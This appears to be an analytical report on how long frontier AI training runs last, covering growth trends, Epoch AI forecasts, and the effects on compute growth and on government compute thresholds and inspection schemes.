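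Asynchronous training removes some of the waiting. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model can't update until the slowest attempt in the batch has finished, which can leave chips idle like those in Olmo 3's training. An asynchronous system updates the model with whatever attempts have finished and lets the others continue. But long attempts then come from an outdated version of the model. If an attempt takes eight hours and the model updates every ten minutes, the model will have changed 48 times by the time it can learn from that attempt. Older attempts are less reliable guides to what the current model should do differently.

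Asynchronous training therefore keeps the chips busy, but the result of an eight-hour attempt still arrives after eight hours. To shorten training, a developer has to reduce the number of successive long attempts. It could train mostly on short tasks and hope that the skills carry over, grade parts of a task separately, or start some attempts from a saved point halfway through. Faster generation also helps, unless most of the attempt is taken up by something other than generation, such as a scientific experiment.

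Recent release schedules leave little time for many rounds of very long attempts. Anthropic's 2026 Opus models came out about 60 days apart, which is enough time for only 180 successive eight-hour rounds. Developers can overlap the training of different models, so the gap between releases is not a strict limit. But if useful training comes to depend on tasks that take days, reinforcement learning could determine how long the whole project takes, even for a developer with enough chips to finish pretraining in a few weeks.

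## How long training runs have lasted, and what follows if they stop lengthening

The largest frontier training runs with a reported length seem to have taken between two and six months. Outsiders rarely know exactly how long a run took, because developers seldom announce when it begins and the published figures are a mix of calendar times, chip-hours and guesses.

### The record

The usual figure for the length of GPT-4's training run is 90 to 100 days. It comes from Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (2023), an article in SemiAnalysis's paid newsletter. OpenAI had kept the model's design secret. Details of the article leaked on Twitter and Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). EPRI and Lee repeat the figure without confirming it.

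Epoch AI's 2024 study of scaling uses a figure of 72 days for the Llama 3.1 405B training run, while EPRI gives 90. The 54 days reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* cover only part of the run. A rough calculation supports the 72-day figure. Training 405 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which 16,000 H100s at 40% utilization would finish in 66 days. If interruptions took up a tenth of the run, it would have lasted 73 days. A 90-day run is still possible if Meta used fewer chips for some of it.

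EPRI inferred the length of Grok 3's pretraining run from two dates. xAI's Memphis cluster was online by September 2, 2024, and Grok 3 finished pretraining in early January 2025, about 120 days later. The run could have been shorter if xAI didn't start training right away, or longer if it began on part of the cluster before September.

Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi, has the longest run on EPRI's list, at 180 days. TII's *Falcon-180B*, the model's information page, says training started in early 2023 on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips. The Decoder (2023) reported that training used about 7 million chip-hours. All 4,096 chips running continuously could have supplied that in about 71 days. If the run did take 180 days, it used only about 1,600 chips on average. Falcon-180B is weak evidence that a developer would choose to train for six months if it could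 use all its chips throughout.

Public research centers disclose much more. ALIA-40B, a 40-billion-parameter model from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), had an even longer run than Falcon. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) estimates about 215 days of effective training time, while BSC's *ALIA, Europe's first public, open and multilingual AI infrastructure* gives more than eight months. Interruptions may explain the difference. The supercomputer was new, its hardware often failed, and once other users had access, each restarted job had to queue for free machines.

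BSC's *ALIA 40b* reports that the model used 1,024 to 2,048 chips. Even 2,048 chips running for 215 days supply 10.6 million chip-hours, which 100,000 similar chips could supply in less than five days. BSC trained for a long time because it had few chips, an approach broadly in line with the case for longer runs.

*Apertus* (2025), a report on an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, shows how much a run's length depends on what the developer counts. The main run used about 6 million chip-hours, or 61 days on 4,096 chips, excluding failures, downtime and early performance problems. The developers estimate that repeating the run with everything already set up would realistically take about 90 days.

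| Model | Year of release | Run length | Chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 90–100 days | Undisclosed | Newsletter report |
| Falcon-180B | 2023 | 180 days | Up to 4,096 | Secondhand; chip-hours suggest a partly used cluster |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 72–90 days | About 16,000 | Outside estimates |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | About 120 days | At least 100,000 | Inferred from two dates |
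| ALIA-40B | 2025 | Over 8 months | 1,024–2,048 | Developer |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | About 90 days | 4,096 | Developer's estimate for a repeat run |
| Olmo 3 32B | 2025 | 47 days, without post-training | Up to 1,024 | Developer |

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) notes that frontier developers have published fewer training details in recent years. Even for 2023, it had training compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable models. EPRI could not establish how many chips xAI had online when it trained Grok 4, a 2025 model whose training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, was still the largest known to Epoch AI in September 2026.

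### How fast runs have lengthened

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for run length, each from a different sample. EPRI uses the rate of 26% a year from *The length of time spent training notable models is growing* (Emberson, 2024). The sample goes back to 2010 and covers models that were state of the art, highly cited, widely used or historically important. Many are small academic models, which may be trained for only a few days.

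Training runs for models among the ten largest at release have lengthened by about 50% a year since 2018. For language models among the five largest, Epoch AI found growth of 40% a year since 2020, based on 38 models, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 50%. The difference between these rates may be mostly noise, since their ranges overlap.

The best-known runs give a lower rate. From GPT-4 to Grok 3, run length rose from about 95 days to 120 in just under two years, or 13% a year. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and neither length is certain. But 13% is also the initial growth rate in Epoch AI's median projection from May 2025, which starts at 100 days. At the low end of that projection, competitive pressure keeps runs at 100 days. At the high end, run length grows by 31% a year at first and eventually levels off at about nine months.

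The next table starts every trend from 100 days at the beginning of 2025 and shows when it would reach the 8.6-month optimum.

| Source of growth rate | Growth per year | Run length at end of 2026 | Reaches 8.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's median projection | 13% | 128 days | Late 2032 |
| Middle of EPRI's forecast | 15% | 132 days | Late 2031 |
| Notable models since 2010 | 26% | 159 days | Early 2029 |
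| Largest language models since 2020 | 40% | 196 days | Late 2027 |
| Ten largest models since 2018 | 53% | 234 days | Spring 2027 |

The date changes by almost six years depending on the choice of sample. The faster rates describe the frontier better, but they are based partly on years when runs were short and easy to extend. A developer could extend a run from two weeks to a month without disrupting its release schedule, but going from four months to eight is much more disruptive.

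### How much of compute growth came from longer runs

To find out what drove the growth of training compute, Epoch AI measured three of the factors in the compute identity for the ten largest models at each point since 2018. It fitted an exponential trend to each factor, then repeated the calculation on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the results varied.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
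|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 times | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
| Run length | 1.53 times | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 times | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply. Run length's share is ln 1.53 ÷ (ln 1.69 + ln 1.53 + ln 1.41), or about 33%.

Multiplying the three rates gives growth of 3.65 times a year, less than the 4.17 times that Epoch AI measured directly for training compute. The main reason for the difference is missing data. Some models have a published chip count but no run length, for example, so each trend comes from a different set of models. For the models with all three figures, the product grew 4.27 times a year, close to the direct measurement.

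Utilization could be a fourth factor. Among the 22 models with a utilization estimate, it grew by a factor of about 1.1 per year, enough to account for 7% of the growth. Epoch AI left it out because the sample was small and the trend was weak.

The result changes little when the sample includes the five or fifteen largest models instead of the ten largest. With only the top five, however, the share from the number of chips rises to 48%, which leaves less for run length and chip speed. About a third is a reasonable estimate of run length's share, but the true figure could easily be a quarter.

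### The forecast for May 2027

In 2025 Epoch AI forecast that training runs for frontier language models would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. It made the forecast by repeatedly drawing a growth trend and a limit at random from their uncertainty ranges and calculating when the trend would reach the limit.

Most of the uncertainty about the date comes from the limit on run length. If software improves twofold a year, the limit is 12.1 months, and runs on the same central trend would reach it in about May 2028. If software improves tenfold a year, the limit is 4.6 months, and runs would have reached it in mid-2025.

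If run lengths grow 1.4 times a year, working backward from May 2027 gives about 123 days in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3, and this fits Grok 3 well. The same trend gives about 227 days, or seven and a half months, for December 2026. The lengths of this year's largest runs would test the trend most directly, but the leading companies have mostly kept such details private.

Hardware provides an indirect test. If training compute had kept growing by 4.2 times a year since Grok 3, the largest run would now use about 5.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's New Carlisle site has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, a run of that size would occupy the whole site for 219 days, close to the forecast. At Colossus 2, with a projected 1.1 million H100 equivalents, the same run would take 139 days.

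But there may not have been a run of that size. New Carlisle could repeat the largest known run, Grok 4's, in about three weeks. If developers have put most of their new chips into experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers, they have had little need to lengthen pretraining. Frequent releases also discourage seven-month runs, although a company can overlap its runs.

May 2027 therefore looks early, because it requires run length to keep growing at 40% a year. EPRI expected growth to slow sharply, as did Epoch AI in its own median projection. Competition may well keep runs from lengthening beyond four or five months, long before they reach the limit set by technological progress.

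### What happens to compute growth

Epoch AI warned that if training runs stop lengthening, compute growth could slow after 2027 unless developers build clusters faster or train across more of them.

If training runs stopped lengthening, the number of chips would have to grow by a factor of 2.59 a year (1.69 × 1.53, from the decomposition) to keep compute growing at the same rate.

| | Runs keep lengthening | Runs stop lengthening, compute slows | Runs stop lengthening, chip growth speeds up |
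|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in chips | 1.69 times | 1.69 times | 2.59 times |
| Yearly growth in training compute | 3.65 times | 2.38 times | 3.65 times |
| Chips after five years | 14 times as many | 14 times as many | 116 times as many |
| Training compute after five years | 640 times as much | 77 times as much | 640 times as much |

Going by the last column, a developer that starts with 100,000 chips would have 11.6 million after five years instead of 1.4 million. At the price of $31,000 per chip given earlier, the cluster would cost about $360 billion instead of $43 billion. In Epoch AI's median projection, runs lengthen slowly and the largest training cluster of 2030 costs $200 billion.

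*Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, a draft on a preview copy of Epoch AI's website, makes a similar comparison with language models released since 2020. Their training compute grew by 4.8 times a year. The draft also calculates how much compute each model's hardware would have supplied in a full year, running at the speed at which the model trained. That full-year figure grew by only 3.2 times a year. A tenfold increase takes about a year and a half at the faster rate and two years at the slower one.

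The lower rate of 3.2 is uncertain. Only 19 of the 42 models had both a compute estimate and a run length, and the 90% interval is 2.3 to 4.3. The draft is also inconsistent. Elsewhere it gives 2.4 times a year as the growth in computing power used for frontier training, and it has two intervals for when runs will reach a year in length, 2026 to 2036 and February 2028 to November 2030. The direction of the effect is sound, but the 3.2 figure is not very reliable.

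Chip growth has sped up at the leading companies. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* shows Anthropic's spending on compute quadrupling each year and OpenAI's tripling. If a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing speed each year, tripling spending buys about 4 times as much. That would keep training compute close to its historical trend without longer runs, if training gets a constant share of the chips.

The world's supply of AI compute grows more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the most recent year, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the total in 2025. If their use grew 4.2-fold a year and the total grew 2.6-fold, they would need all of the world's AI compute after two and a half to three and a half years. They would struggle to get enough well before then, because other customers also want chips.

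If training runs stopped getting longer, compute growth probably wouldn't slow immediately, but developers would lose one of the easier ways to sustain that growth at about the time the others become harder.

Investment affects long-range forecasts more than run length or chip efficiency does. In Epoch AI's projections, varying run length or chip efficiency across its plausible range changed training compute in 2030 by a factor of 3 to 10, while varying investment changed it by a factor of about 300. A fall in AI spending would slow the growth of training compute far more than a nine-month cap on runs.

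### Compute thresholds and inspections

Run length also matters to governments that use training compute to decide which models need oversight, because a longer run lets a smaller cluster reach a given threshold. The table uses the chips from the earlier example, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, 40% utilization and 1.4 kW of power.

| Run length | Chips needed for 10²⁵ FLOP | Chips needed for 10²⁶ FLOP | Peak power for 10²⁶ FLOP |
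|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9,500 | 95,000 | 133 MW |
| 3 months | 3,200 | 32,000 | 44 MW |
| 9 months | 1,060 | 10,600 | 15 MW |
| 18 months | 530 | 5,300 | 7 MW |

Training with 8-bit numbers could halve these chip counts.

Suppose a government wants to detect any run above 10²⁶ FLOP and monitors only clusters with more than 20,000 chips. A cluster just below the cutoff could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 145 days. To set the cutoff safely, the government has to estimate how long a run might last.

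The nine-month figure is a poor guide for this purpose because it assumes that a long run will lose to competitors with newer chips and methods. An international agreement restricting large training runs would also restrict those competitors, and might slow the research that makes old methods obsolete. If software progress stopped but chips kept improving by a factor of 1.35 a year, the optimal run would last 3.3 years, and about 2,400 chips could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. A government that secretly breaks an agreement may also care little about getting the most compute per dollar.

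In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 chips, and that it could also link several clusters. In their example, 20 sites with 5,000 chips each carry out a run that needs 100,000 chips, and they argue that a state could afford this even if the distance between sites added 30% to the cost. For a nine-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP, two or three such sites would be enough. They therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory onward rather than relying on finding secret data centers.

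Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. One method is compute accounting, in which each data center keeps a record of its work and inspectors check the record, for example by rerunning some of the jobs at a site that both sides trust. The aim is to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a prohibited run.

With the chips in the table, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, whatever the run length. But a longer run is easier to hide among other work. At a site with 100,000 chips, a three-month run would use 32% of the chip-hours available in that time, a nine-month run 11%, and an 18-month run 5%. Detecting longer runs therefore requires more accurate records, and requires inspectors to add up unexplained chip-hours over years instead of starting from zero at each visit.

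Short runs need large clusters, which are hard to hide, but they leave inspectors little time to detect them. A cluster of 100,000 chips can reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, so a run could start and finish between two quarterly inspections. Colossus 2's projected capacity could supply the same compute in under three days, although limits on batch size would probably make a real run take longer. A later inspection might still uncover a violation, but by then the model would exist, and someone could have copied it.

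For large sites, inspectors would need continuous monitoring or hardware that can't support a large run. Scher and Thiergart are particularly hopeful about limiting the connections between chips. Chips in a group of 128 could communicate quickly with each other, but the group's outside connection would be fast enough only for the text that a finished model receives and produces, not for the updates that chips exchange during training. On its own, such a group would take about 62 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. This approach could fail if developers learn to train with much less communication between groups, which researchers in distributed training are already trying to do.
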